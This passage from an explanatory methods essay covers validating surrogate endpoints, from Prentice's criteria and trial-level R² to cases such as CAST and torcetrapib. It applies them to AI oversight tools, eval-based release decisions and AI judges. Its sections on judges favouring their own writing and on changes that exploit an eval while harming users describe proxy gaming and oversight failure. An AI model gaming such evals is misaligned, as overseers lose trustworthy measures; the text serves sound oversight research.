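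When the surrogate and the outcome are normally distributed and measured on standardised scales, the proportion explained equals the adjusted correlation divided by the relative effect. A treatment with little effect on the outcome can therefore make a mediocre surrogate look excellent. For example, a correlation of 0.6 and a relative effect of 0.3 give a proportion of 2.

Buyse and Molenberghs applied all three measures to a trial of interferon in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. They asked whether losing two lines on an eye chart by six months could stand in for losing three lines by one year. The drug was harmful: by one year, 54% of treated patients had lost three lines, compared with 38% on placebo.

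| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion explained | 0.45 | −0.30 to 4.35 |
| Relative effect | 0.94 | 0.20 to 3.15 |
| Adjusted association (odds ratio) | 18.5 | 8.9 to 38.8 |

The trial showed that early and late vision loss are very strongly correlated in individual patients, but it was far too small to show how well a treatment's effect on early loss predicts its effect on late loss. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results, the interval for the relative effect would have narrowed to between 0.73 and 1.20. An AI study of ordinary size will probably also find a convincing correlation between proxy and detection, but give an imprecise estimate of what a developer needs to know, which is how well a tool's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on detection.

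### Passing the test

To check Prentice's condition, researchers usually test whether the treatment still has an effect after adjustment for the surrogate. A significant effect counts against the surrogate, but a non-significant one may only mean that the study was small. Freedman and colleagues make this point and describe their cholesterol data only as consistent with the condition. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, an analysis of a cancer trial, less cautiously declared the condition satisfied because the remaining effects of treatment on survival had p-values above 0.10.

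A study of 100 flawed programs per group would include about 30 specific critiques from unaided raters and 70 from aided ones. If the true detection rates were 70% for the unaided critiques and 45% for the aided ones, a standard test would miss the difference about a third of the time. A developer could then conclude that the proxy was valid when the tool had made raters slightly worse. Reporting the confidence interval for the remaining effect is safer because it shows how much harm is still consistent with the data.

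Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, point out that an unmeasured cause of both surrogate and outcome can break the surrogacy condition even in a perfect randomised trial. Randomisation makes the aided and unaided raters comparable, but nobody randomises which raters write specific critiques, and more data does not solve this problem.

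Rater skill could be such a cause. Suppose that 30 of every 100 raters are experts who catch 70% of errors, and the other 70 are novices who catch 30%. Without the tool, only the experts write specific critiques, so specificity correlates with error detection entirely because of skill. The tool leads 40 of the novices to write specific critiques too, but nobody catches any more errors. Specificity rises from 30% to 70%, while the detection rate stays at 42%.

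Even if specificity really helps, differences in skill can still make the test give the wrong result. Suppose writing a specific critique raises a novice's detection rate from 30% to 40%. The tool now raises the overall rate to 46%, entirely through specificity. But aided raters who write specific critiques catch 53% of errors, compared with 70% for unaided raters who do, because most of the aided ones are novices. Prentice's condition therefore fails, and a developer using the unaided group's results would have predicted an overall rate of 58%, which is far too high. Comparing raters of equal skill would fix this if the experimenter had measured skill.

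A proxy can also pass validation when it did not cause the improvement in detection. For example, a tool might run each program and show the rater a failed test, which both lets the rater write a specific critique and gives a good reason to reject the program. Detection could rise to 58% and the figures could match Prentice's condition exactly. But if the next version of the tool produced equally specific critiques without running the program, the gain might disappear. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the general point that comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is not equivalent to an experiment that controls the value. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) adds that Prentice's criteria do not rule out the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment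 improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome.

### Carrying the result to another tool

Prentice defined a surrogate relative to the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for comparing two drugs that lower it, but is unlikely to be one for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He hoped that evidence for one treatment could extend to closely related ones, but described himself as "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole concept. One reason was a large trial in which the treated group's blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol improved, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear.

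The relative effect has the same limit. A single trial estimates it for one treatment, and using that estimate to predict the effect of another treatment assumes that the ratio stays the same. Buyse and Molenberghs warn that it may not, particularly if the new treatment works differently. For example, two critic models may both raise specificity by 40 points, one by quoting a failed test and the other merely by writing with more confidence, but the relative effect of the first is a poor predictor of the relative effect of the second.

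In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) check this assumption for each new system. They study AI judges, language models that score other models' answers, and use the judge's score as a surrogate for a more expensive label. They first use one system's answers to learn which label to expect for a given score. For each new system, they then collect a small sample of the expensive labels and test whether the actual and expected labels differ on average. On 4,961 prompts, the learned relationship held for three other systems but failed for a fifth, which was deliberately designed to be unhelpful. Its labels averaged 0.31 lower than expected. The expensive labels came from GPT-5, so the study shows that the check can work but not that the scores match human judgment.

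In the specificity example, the relation learned from unaided raters predicts a detection rate of 58% for aided raters. The actual rate in the bad case is 40.5%, so the average difference is −17.5 points. A sample of 100 aided reviews with known errors would usually reveal a gap that large, but not one of 3 or 4 points. The check is weaker than Prentice's condition because it compares only averages, so a proxy could pass if its errors at different levels cancelled out. It also requires some true outcomes for every new tool.

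In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline for medical trials, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) call Prentice's criteria conceptually important "but of limited usefulness in practice". Many medical researchers now use a different kind of evidence. In *Informed decision‐making*, Weir and Taylor (2022) describe methods that compare treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on the outcome, often across many trials, and use that relation to predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome.

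## Whether gains in a proxy predict gains in the outcome across many trials

The relative effect from one trial of a critic model may not hold for another, but a researcher with results from many trials can check whether it does. Daniels and Hughes published a method for this in 1997, and *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) extends it. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) proposes a related model that also measures how closely surrogate and outcome are associated in individual patients.

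### One point for each trial

On a graph of the results, each trial is a single point. Its horizontal position is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and its vertical position is the effect on the true outcome. The closer the points lie to a sloping line, the better the first effect predicts the second. Buyse and colleagues measure this with the trial-level R²,

trial-level R² = covariance(a, b)² ÷ (variance(a) × variance(b)),

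where a is the effect on the surrogate and b the effect on the outcome in the same trial. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in b between trials that a straight line based on a accounts for. A fuller version also uses the surrogate's average level in the untreated group as a predictor.

The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome among individuals, after adjusting for trial and treatment. It extends the adjusted association to several trials. Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid if both this R² and the trial-level R² are sufficiently close to 1.

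Suppose five trials each test a different critic model. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with two possible sets of detection results.

| Critic model | Gain in specificity | Gain in detection if the relation is close | Gain in detection if the relation is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 14 |
| B | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 11 | 17 |
| D | 40 | 17 | 8 |
| E | 50 | 20 | 18 |
| Trial-level R² | | 0.98 | 0.10 |

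Detection rises by 12 points on average in both columns, and every critic model raises it. Even with the loose relation, a developer could reasonably expect a sixth critic model of the same kind to raise detection, but knowing how much it raised specificity would hardly improve the prediction.

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients, to see whether the time until the cancer progressed could stand in for survival. Four points were too few, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave 50 units. The trial-level R² was about 0.94 and the individual-level R² about 0.89. In the macular degeneration trial, where the relative effect had been too imprecise to be useful, splitting the data by hospital gave 36 units, a trial-level R² of 0.69 and an individual-level R² of 0.48. They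 concluded that vision at six months was not a good surrogate for vision at one year. But all the ovarian trials compared the same two drug combinations, so we can't tell from the close fit whether the relation would hold for a different drug.

A proxy can also be strongly associated with the outcome in individual patients even when gains in the proxy barely predict gains in the outcome across trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast cancer patients who have drug treatment before surgery. Some have no remaining cancer at surgery, which doctors call a pathological complete response. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of later relapse, death or similar events (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet the trial-level R² was 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so a treatment's effect on complete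 responses barely predicted its effect on these later events.

One possible reason is that doctors react to the surrogate. They may give stronger drugs after surgery to patients without a complete response. This would most help the group whose first treatment worked less well. Similarly, a rater might examine a program more closely when the critique is vague.

### The smallest gain that is enough

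It is hard to say how high the trial-level R² should be. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* reviews two objections to this measure. First, a value of 1 never occurs in practice, and nobody has a clear reason for choosing any particular lower value as sufficient. Second, when the value is below 1, some uncertainty about a new treatment's effect on the outcome remains however large the trials are, whereas a large enough trial that measured the outcome directly could remove it.

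*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposes a more practical measure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. To find this threshold, a researcher fits a line through the trials and draws a 95% prediction interval around it, the range expected to contain a new trial's effect on the outcome 95% of the time. The threshold is where this interval stops including zero. For the five critic models, if we ignore measurement error in the gains, the threshold is a 12-point gain in specificity when the relation is close. When the relation is loose, there is no threshold, because the interval includes zero however much specificity rises.

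The surrogate works well in early colorectal cancer. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, analysed ten trials with 10,255 patients, using disease-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies) as the surrogate for overall survival. The treatments' effects on the two had a correlation of 0.94, or an R² of 0.88. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93, so a treatment must cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7% before we can predict that it lengthens life. Because a new trial measures that cut with some error, the whole confidence interval for its hazard ratio should lie below 0.93.

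The same study shows that a single trial can change such a result substantially. Across ten trials of advanced colorectal cancer, the correlation between effects on progression-free survival and overall survival was 0.99. Without one trial of 150 patients, in which the treatment worked extremely well, the correlation fell to 0.74, and the required cut in the rate of progression or death rose from 14% to 23%. The researchers found nothing wrong with that trial and kept it. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that R² was only 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials in advanced disease, and suggests that the growing number of treatments available after progression may weaken the relation.

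The German health technology institute IQWiG uses both measures. According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, it accepts a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of the trial-level correlation is above 0.85, draws no conclusion from it if the upper limit is below 0.7, and applies the threshold effect in the cases between. Fixed cut-offs still produce many mistakes. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) simulated a validation procedure for surrogates of known quality. Surrogates with a true trial-level association of 0.65 wrongly passed as fully validated in about a quarter of simulations. Surrogates that should have passed, with an association of 0.95 and a clear individual-level relation, failed in 25% to 31%.

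### How often medical surrogates pass

Strong trial-level relations are uncommon among tested surrogates. *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* examined 55 cancer drug approvals that the US Food and Drug Administration based on surrogates. It found no formal analysis of the correlation with survival for 25 of them. Nineteen had the most robust kind of analysis. The correlation was 0.7 or lower in 12 of these, between 0.7 and 0.85 in four, and 0.85 or higher in three. A correlation of 0.7 means the surrogate accounts for about half of the variation in treatments' effects on survival.

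*Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* found a similar pattern. Of 38 approved uses with a published correlation between the surrogate and survival, the correlation was low for 21 and high for ten. None of the 38 had a documented survival benefit, so the sample may make surrogates look worse than they generally are. Tumour shrinkage seems especially unreliable. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) covered 63 studies in 20 cancer types and found that the relation between tumour response and survival varied widely, with no clear pattern by cancer type.

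For other diseases, the main problem is missing evidence. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) looked for evidence on 37 markers that the FDA lists for 32 chronic diseases. More than half had no meta-analysis relating treatments' effects on the marker to their effects on a clinical outcome. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Confirming Hope*, points out that the FDA's list doesn't indicate how strong the evidence for each marker is, although drug developers treat the listed markers as accepted. An untested surrogate may still be a good one, but the results for cancer suggest that a developer shouldn't assume a plausible proxy will pass this kind of test, even when it predicts outcomes well in individual cases.

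### Trials of changes to AI systems

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies the trial-level method to products built on language models. Each "trial" is a change to the product, such as a revised prompt or a different model. The proxy is the change's effect on an offline evaluation, and the outcome is its effect on users. Companies normally measure the outcome with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. If the offline evaluation predicts the effect on users well enough, the company can release some changes without an A/B test.

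Schultzberg separates four claims that people make when they call an eval valid. The last column of the table applies each claim to a critic model and the specificity of its critiques.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Equivalent for critique specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | An AI judge and people agree about individual outputs | An AI grader and a person agree on which critiques are specific |
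| Cross-system | A benchmark and human preferences rank different models alike | Experts prefer the critic models that score highest on specificity |
| Unit-level | Proxy and outcome fit Prentice's condition within one trial | Specific critiques go with the same detection rate with or without the tool |
| Trial-level | Many changes' effects on the proxy predict their effects on the outcome | Tools that raise specificity more also raise detection more |

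Deciding whether to release a change based on an eval requires trial-level validity, which unit-level validity does not guarantee. Schultzberg proves that the two are logically independent by constructing examples in which each holds without the other. For example, changes might each raise the proxy by either 1 or 2 units. Within every trial, the change affects the outcome only through the proxy, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. But the rise in the proxy improves the outcome in half of the trials and worsens it in the other half, by exactly 1 unit regardless of how much the proxy rose. A developer who knows the gain in the proxy still faces a 50% chance of harm. Critic models would behave like this if specific critiques guided raters to real faults in some trials and distracted them in others.

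In the opposite case, each change raises the proxy and the outcome by the same average amount, but individual users' scores on the two vary for unrelated reasons. Among users of the same version, the proxy then doesn't help predict the outcome. Prentice's condition also fails, because knowing which version a user had helps predict the outcome even when the user's proxy score is known. But the proxy is perfect for deciding which changes to release, because its average gain equals the outcome's in every trial. Both cases are extreme, but complete response in breast cancer comes close to the first.

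### Noise and the decision to release

A company's records contain estimates of each change's effects, and the errors in them make a good proxy look worse than it is. Schultzberg's example is an AI agent for customer support. The eval measures how often the agent's replies resolve a customer's problem, and the outcome is how often the problem really stays resolved for seven days without help from a person. Suppose the true trial-level R² is 0.6. The R² that a developer would calculate from the records is

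observed R² = reliability of eval effects × reliability of user effects × true R²,

where reliability is the variance of the true effects divided by that variance plus the variance of the errors. The true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. For effects on users, both variances are 0.09 and the reliability is 0.5. The observed R² is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a developer could abandon a useful eval because the A/B tests were too small.

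Experimenters can correct for these errors by estimating their variances and subtracting them from the observed variances before calculating R². Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with errors as large as the true variation and a true R² of 0.5. The uncorrected R² averaged 0.13 and the corrected R² averaged 0.53, although the corrected figure was typically off by about 0.17 in any one set of records. The method assumes that errors in the two effects are unrelated, which may not be true if both measurements come from the same user sessions. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, a true R² of 0.60 appeared as 0.98.

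With the corrected relation, a developer can set a rule for new changes. Schultzberg's rule releases a change if the probability that it fails to improve the outcome is at most 10%, drops it if the probability that it improves the outcome is at most 10%, and otherwise sends it to an A/B test. For the support agent, the threshold for releasing a change is an observed gain of 2.94 points on the eval. At that gain, the model predicts that the share of problems really resolved will rise by about 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Zero is 1.28 standard deviations below that prediction, so under a normal distribution the probability of no improvement is 10%.

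Schultzberg calls this boundary a surrogate threshold effect, after Burzykowski and Buyse, although the 10% limit is less strict than their 95% interval. The rule releases 14% of changes and drops the 6% that score below −3.02 points. The other 80% still need an A/B test, even though an R² of 0.6 is higher than that of most of the cancer surrogates. The threshold falls to 1.85 points with an R² of 0.9 and rises to 4.84 with an R² of 0.3.

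These thresholds assume that the developer knows the true relation. In simulations, the developer had to estimate it from past changes and aimed for an error rate of 5%. With 100 past changes, 20% of the sets of records produced a rule that released harmful or useless changes at a rate above 5%. With 400 past changes, 6% of the sets did.

### A judge that treats two versions differently

Random errors shrink as the eval grows, but an AI judge's errors may not. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good replies and correctly fails 95% of bad ones, and a change raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured gain is 1.7 points instead of 2. This matters little, because the judge shrinks every change's effect by the same 15% and the trial-level R² stays the same.

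Now suppose the judge passes only 87% of good replies from the new version, perhaps because it dislikes their style. It passes

0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55% of the old replies, and

0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30% of the new ones.

A true gain of 2.0 points now appears as a loss of 0.25. A larger eval would only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer. If the developer knew only that the judge's accuracy differed by at most three points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

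The developer can correct for this by having people label samples of output from both versions, then estimating the judge's accuracy on each. A single figure for the judge's agreement with people would hide the difference in accuracy between versions. This problem can also affect critiques. Schultzberg cites evidence that language models favour their own writing, so an AI grader might overrate critiques from a critic model built on the same system, making their quality appear to improve when it hasn't.

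### Clear headlines and clicks

Schultzberg ran the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a US media site that had tested different headlines for the same article on randomly assigned readers. After he excluded headlines that few people saw and tests with faulty randomisation, 183 headline changes remained. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, rated each headline five times from 0 to 100. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

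The corrected R² was 0.023, so the ratings barely predicted which headline would attract more clicks. Noise doesn't explain this, because the reliabilities were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, and random error would have reduced the observed R² by only about a third. The calculated threshold for release was a gain of 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100. Under the rule, all 183 changes therefore went to an A/B test, which is the correct result for a proxy this weak.

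The explanation may be that the judge was told to rate how clearly a headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to force a click. Holding back the point may attract more clicks. The result is therefore poor evidence about evals in general, and an eval aimed at predicting clicks might have done better. But the result does show that precise measurement can't fix a proxy that measures something other than the outcome. A developer who scores critiques for clarity or politeness could make the same mistake.

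### Mixing unlike changes

The calculation also requires that past changes and the new one belong to the same class, meaning that the same relation between proxy and outcome applies to all of them. Combining trials from different classes can create a relation that doesn't exist in any single class, even though the additional points make the estimate more precise.

Suppose revised prompts change both the eval and the outcome by −3 units on average, and new models change both by +3. Within each class, the effects vary around these averages with a variance of 1, and the two effects are unrelated, so the R² is 0. On a graph of all the changes, however, the prompts form a cloud at the bottom left and the models a cloud at the top right, and a line through both clouds has an R² of 0.81. The line only reflects that new models do better than revised prompts on both measures, so it doesn't help a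 developer choose between two prompts.

In a less extreme simulation, Schultzberg combined a class with an R² of 0.72 and one with an R² of 0.02. The combined R² was 0.27, which was accurate for neither class. When he applied the combined rule, with a target error rate of 5%, to the weaker class, 10.6% of the released changes failed to improve the outcome. Comparisons between whole AI models are especially prone to this problem because a newer model tends to be better at nearly everything.

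Medical researchers have the same concern about combining trials of different kinds of drug. Poad, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*, studied treatment classes separately because earlier work had suggested that a surrogate could be valid for one class and not another. The 2019 extension of Daniels and Hughes's method allows the relation between surrogate and outcome to differ between classes, while using some information from the other classes to estimate each one. In its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, the FDA warns that a surrogate suitable for one development programme may not suit another, partly because its suitability depends on how the drug works.

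### Outcomes that nobody measures any more

When a company starts releasing changes based on their eval scores, it stops running A/B tests on them. It still measures outcomes for changes with mid-range eval gains, but not for those with the largest gains. If large gains stop helping users, the remaining A/B tests may not show it.

Schultzberg simulated changes that began to exploit the eval. Users benefited as before from true eval gains of up to 2 points, but beyond that, the benefits shrank as the gains grew and eventually turned into harm. The company still released about 19 of every 150 proposed changes. Of those releases, 31% failed to improve the outcome, about three times the promised limit of 10%. A statistical monitor of the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulated runs.

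The remedy is to audit a random share of the changes that the company would have released on the eval alone, by running an A/B test on each. Random selection matters because a team that chose which releases to check might leave out the ones most likely to disappoint. In the simulation, auditing 40% of releases detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically within three or four rounds of changes. A smaller share would also work eventually, but more harmful changes would get through first. Audits need not delay releases, because each can run alongside the release while a small fraction of users keep the old version.

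### From clicks to caught errors

Most of this applies to oversight tools. Each trial compares raters with and without a tool. The proxy effect might be the gain in specificity, and the outcome effect is the change in the detection rate. But the developer also needs to know how well the proxy predicts the false alarm rate, because a proxy gain above the threshold for detection may still come with too many false alarms.

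In an oversight experiment, the same rater reads the critique and gives the verdict, so the experimenter can examine the individual-level association too. Schultzberg's evals don't allow this, because the offline eval scores replies while the A/B test measures users, and the company never has both measurements for the same person. But using the same raters for both measurements probably makes the errors in the two estimated effects related. If the aided raters happen to get easier programs, their critiques will probably be more specific and they will also catch more errors. Across many small trials, these chance differences can make the estimated effects correlate even if the tools' true effects are unrelated. The experimenter has to subtract this shared error as well, or measure specificity and detection on separate sets of programs.

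Noise is likely to be a bigger problem in oversight trials than in website experiments, where clicks are recorded automatically. With 100 flawed programs per group and detection rates near 50%, the standard error of a tool's effect on detection is about 7 percentage points. If the true effects of different tools also have a standard deviation of 7 points, the reliability of the measured effects is 0.5, and even a perfect proxy would show an R² of at most 0.5 before correction for noise. With 400 programs per group, the limit would be 0.8.

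Another difficulty is that few developers are likely to have measured detection for 100 oversight tools, let alone 400. They can't safely reach those numbers by combining critic models with search aids, or novices with experts. Sharing results would help only if experimenters recorded the same things. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, for example, shows that only 14 of 57 trials reported late-stage cancers consistently and at the time when a surrogate would be most useful.

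The trials that exist may also be a biased sample. A team will probably run an expensive detection experiment only if a critic model already writes good critiques. Schultzberg shows that when records include only changes that passed such a screen, the noise correction can give an R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6. A developer who knows what the screen was can allow for it, but readers of published experiments usually won't know.

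Random audits are even more important for oversight than for clicks. A company that stops running A/B tests on its website can still see its total clicks fall. If a developer adopts critic models because their critiques are more specific, and stops testing whether they help raters detect errors, the errors that raters miss go unrecorded until one causes visible trouble. An audit would randomly select some of the adopted tools and test raters with and without each one, using outputs whose errors the experimenter already knows.

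## How a treatment can improve a marker and fail the patient

A low trial-level R² tells a developer that gains in a proxy do not predict gains in the outcome, but not why. Medical researchers have looked hard for the reasons, because some of their own failures killed patients. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, gave four, which the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints:

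- The marker is not on the causal path from the disease to the harm.
- The disease harms patients by several paths, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the marker.
- The treatment works by a path that the marker misses, or the marker is too insensitive to register the effect.
- The treatment has further effects of its own, unrelated to the disease.

A marker that misses how a treatment works can make a good treatment look useless, while the other problems can make a useless or harmful one look good. Researchers often have to guess which problem explains a particular failure, because a trial that counts deaths can show that a treatment caused them without showing how.

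### Markers off the causal path

HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that the immune system needs, so doctors count these cells to track the disease. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, note that pregnant women with high CD4 counts are less likely to pass HIV to their babies. But the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both her CD4 count and the risk to the baby. Giving the mother the drug interleukin-2 late in pregnancy would raise her CD4 count without reducing the virus, so Fleming and Powers conclude that it would not protect the baby.

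The ESPRIT trial, published in 2009, randomly assigned 4,111 people with HIV to antiretroviral drugs with or without interleukin-2 and followed them for about seven years. Interleukin-2 raised CD4 counts by about 160 cells per cubic millimetre compared with the control group, but the two groups had nearly the same rate of serious infections and deaths. Perhaps the extra cells did not protect patients as well as the cells that HIV had destroyed. If so, the same CD4 count can indicate different levels of protection depending on what raised it.

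In oversight, rater skill can affect both specificity and error detection, as a virus can affect both a marker and the patient's health. A tool that raises only specificity may therefore not help anyone catch more errors.

### Paths that the treatment leaves alone

Fleming and Powers describe a Swedish trial that compared two whooping cough vaccines with a control that contained no whooping cough component. One vaccine reduced cases by 85% and the other by 58%, but the weaker vaccine produced higher levels of the two antibodies that researchers regarded as leading markers of protection. The better vaccine contained two additional components of the bacterium, and the immune response to these probably explains its advantage, although its antibodies may also have lasted longer. Someone relying on the two antibodies alone would have correctly concluded that both vaccines worked, but would have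 chosen the weaker one. A developer choosing between two critic models could be misled in the same way, for example by counting only comments about security flaws when one model also helps raters find other kinds of bug.

The cancer drug bevacizumab blocks the growth of blood vessels that feed tumours. The E2100 trial randomly assigned 722 women with metastatic breast cancer to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without bevacizumab. Median progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grew or the patient died, was 11.8 months with bevacizumab and 5.9 without it. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA provisionally approved this use in 2008. Two later trials found that bevacizumab delayed progression by only about one to three months and again did not clearly lengthen life. The FDA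 withdrew the approval in 2011.

Researchers disagree about why the delay did not lead to longer survival. Tumours may switch to other ways of growing when a drug blocks one, which would make this a case of untreated paths. The drug's side effects, which include high blood pressure and bleeding, may have cancelled some of the benefit. Treatments given after the cancer progressed may also have made a difference in survival harder to detect. The estimated death rate in E2100 was 12% lower with bevacizumab, and the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The trial therefore shows that a large gain in the marker did not bring a comparable gain in survival, but it does not show that the drug shortened lives.

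Buyse and colleagues are sceptical of biological explanations for such discrepancies in cancer trials. They argue that direct effects of treatment, differences between patients and changes of treatment in response to the marker are enough to explain the data, and that one cannot tell from the data whether a further biological explanation is true.

Even a marker on the main path can mislead if researchers measure it at the wrong time. Fleming and Powers describe a trial of reteplase and alteplase, two drugs that dissolve the clot that causes a heart attack. After 90 minutes, reteplase had restored full blood flow in 60% of patients, compared with 45% for alteplase. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% of those on reteplase died within 30 days, compared with 7.22% on alteplase. Researchers then looked back at the first trial and saw that at 30 minutes, only 27% of patients on reteplase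 had full flow, compared with 39% on alteplase. Early flow may matter more, but nobody knew how much flow patients needed, or how soon, to survive. Measuring raters' attention only at the start of a session could mislead an experimenter in a similar way.

### Benefits that the marker misses

Children with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, get repeated serious infections because their white blood cells cannot kill some bacteria properly. Fleming and Powers describe a trial in which the drug interferon-gamma reduced the rate of these infections by 70%. The drug had no detectable effect on how well the cells killed bacteria or on their production of superoxide, a chemical they use to do so. The researchers had seriously considered using these two markers as the main outcomes to make the trial smaller and shorter, and if they had, they would probably have abandoned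 an effective drug.

A search aid might similarly lead raters to check more claims and catch more errors without making their written critiques any more specific. A developer who chose between tools by how specific the critiques were would then reject a good one.

### Further effects of the treatment

People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore gave encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress these beats, to more than a quarter of a million US patients a year. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed, then randomly assigned them to continue on a drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Fleming and Powers say the death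 rate tripled, although these final counts give a ratio of about 2.4.

Most of the extra deaths came from disturbances of heart rhythm (43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo), so the drugs apparently caused the kind of death that doctors prescribed them to prevent. But deaths from other heart problems were also more common on the drugs (17, compared with 5 on placebo), and non-fatal rhythm problems were equally common in the two groups. Fleming and Powers think the drugs probably caused the extra deaths through effects that the marker did not capture. The trial's investigators said the mechanism was unknown.

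The same thing could happen in oversight if a critic model made critiques more specific but also led raters to stop looking for faults themselves. Specificity would rise with each fault the critic named, but it would not reflect the faults that raters no longer found on their own.

A marker can correlate strongly with survival even when the treatment that improves it does harm, as a trial in kidney disease shows. Patients with kidney failure often have too few red blood cells, and those with a lower haematocrit (the share of the blood that consists of red cells) are more likely to die. In the Normal Hematocrit Trial, 1,233 patients received either a standard or a high dose of epoetin, a drug that raises haematocrit. Fleming and Powers report that with both doses, patients who reached a higher haematocrit did better. Over the whole trial, the risk of death was about 30% lower for every ten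 points higher a patient's haematocrit was. But the high dose led to a 30% higher rate of death or heart attack than the standard dose.

Fleming and Powers attribute the harm partly to blood clots. The correlation may have persisted because the sickest patients had a low haematocrit whatever their dose. The critic model in the worked example showed the same pattern, more than doubling specificity but slightly lowering detection.

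### Torcetrapib and the two kinds of cholesterol

HDL cholesterol is often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. LDL cholesterol is the "bad" kind. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL and lowers LDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between the particles that carry it in the blood. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) summarises the main trial, in which 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk took the statin atorvastatin with either torcetrapib or a placebo.

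| Result | Torcetrapib and statin | Statin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HDL at 12 months (mg/dl) | +34.2 | +0.5 |
| Change in LDL at 12 months (mg/dl) | −21.5 | +0.9 |
| Change in systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | +5.4 | +0.9 |
| Major cardiovascular events | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Deaths from any cause | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Both cholesterol markers had improved, but the investigators stopped the trial after a median of 550 days because of the extra events and deaths. It should have lasted about four and a half years.

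The data fit poorly with Fleming and Powers's suggestion that the drug's effect on blood pressure may explain the harm. The American College of Cardiology points out that, among patients on torcetrapib, those whose systolic pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg were *less* likely to die than the others (0.9% against 1.5%). Deaths were more common among those with larger changes in potassium and bicarbonate. This suggests a role for aldosterone, a hormone that affects the balance of salts in the blood and that torcetrapib increased. But the patients in these comparisons, who all took the drug, may have differed in ways other than their response to it. Deaths from causes other than heart disease also doubled, from 20 to 40. The investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

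Later trials of related drugs help explain why torcetrapib failed. In the dal-OUTCOMES trial of 15,871 patients, dalcetrapib raised HDL by roughly 30%, had little effect on LDL and did not reduce cardiovascular events. In the REVEAL trial of 30,449 patients, anacetrapib doubled HDL, also lowered LDL, and reduced major coronary events from 11.8% to 10.8%. Blocking CETP is therefore not always harmful, and the extra deaths with torcetrapib probably came from effects specific to that drug. The results also suggest that raising HDL does little good by itself, so torcetrapib may have failed both because HDL was off the causal path and because the drug had other, dangerous effects. Dalcetrapib largely lacked those effects, but HDL was still not a useful surrogate in its trial.

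### ACCORD and a lower target for blood sugar

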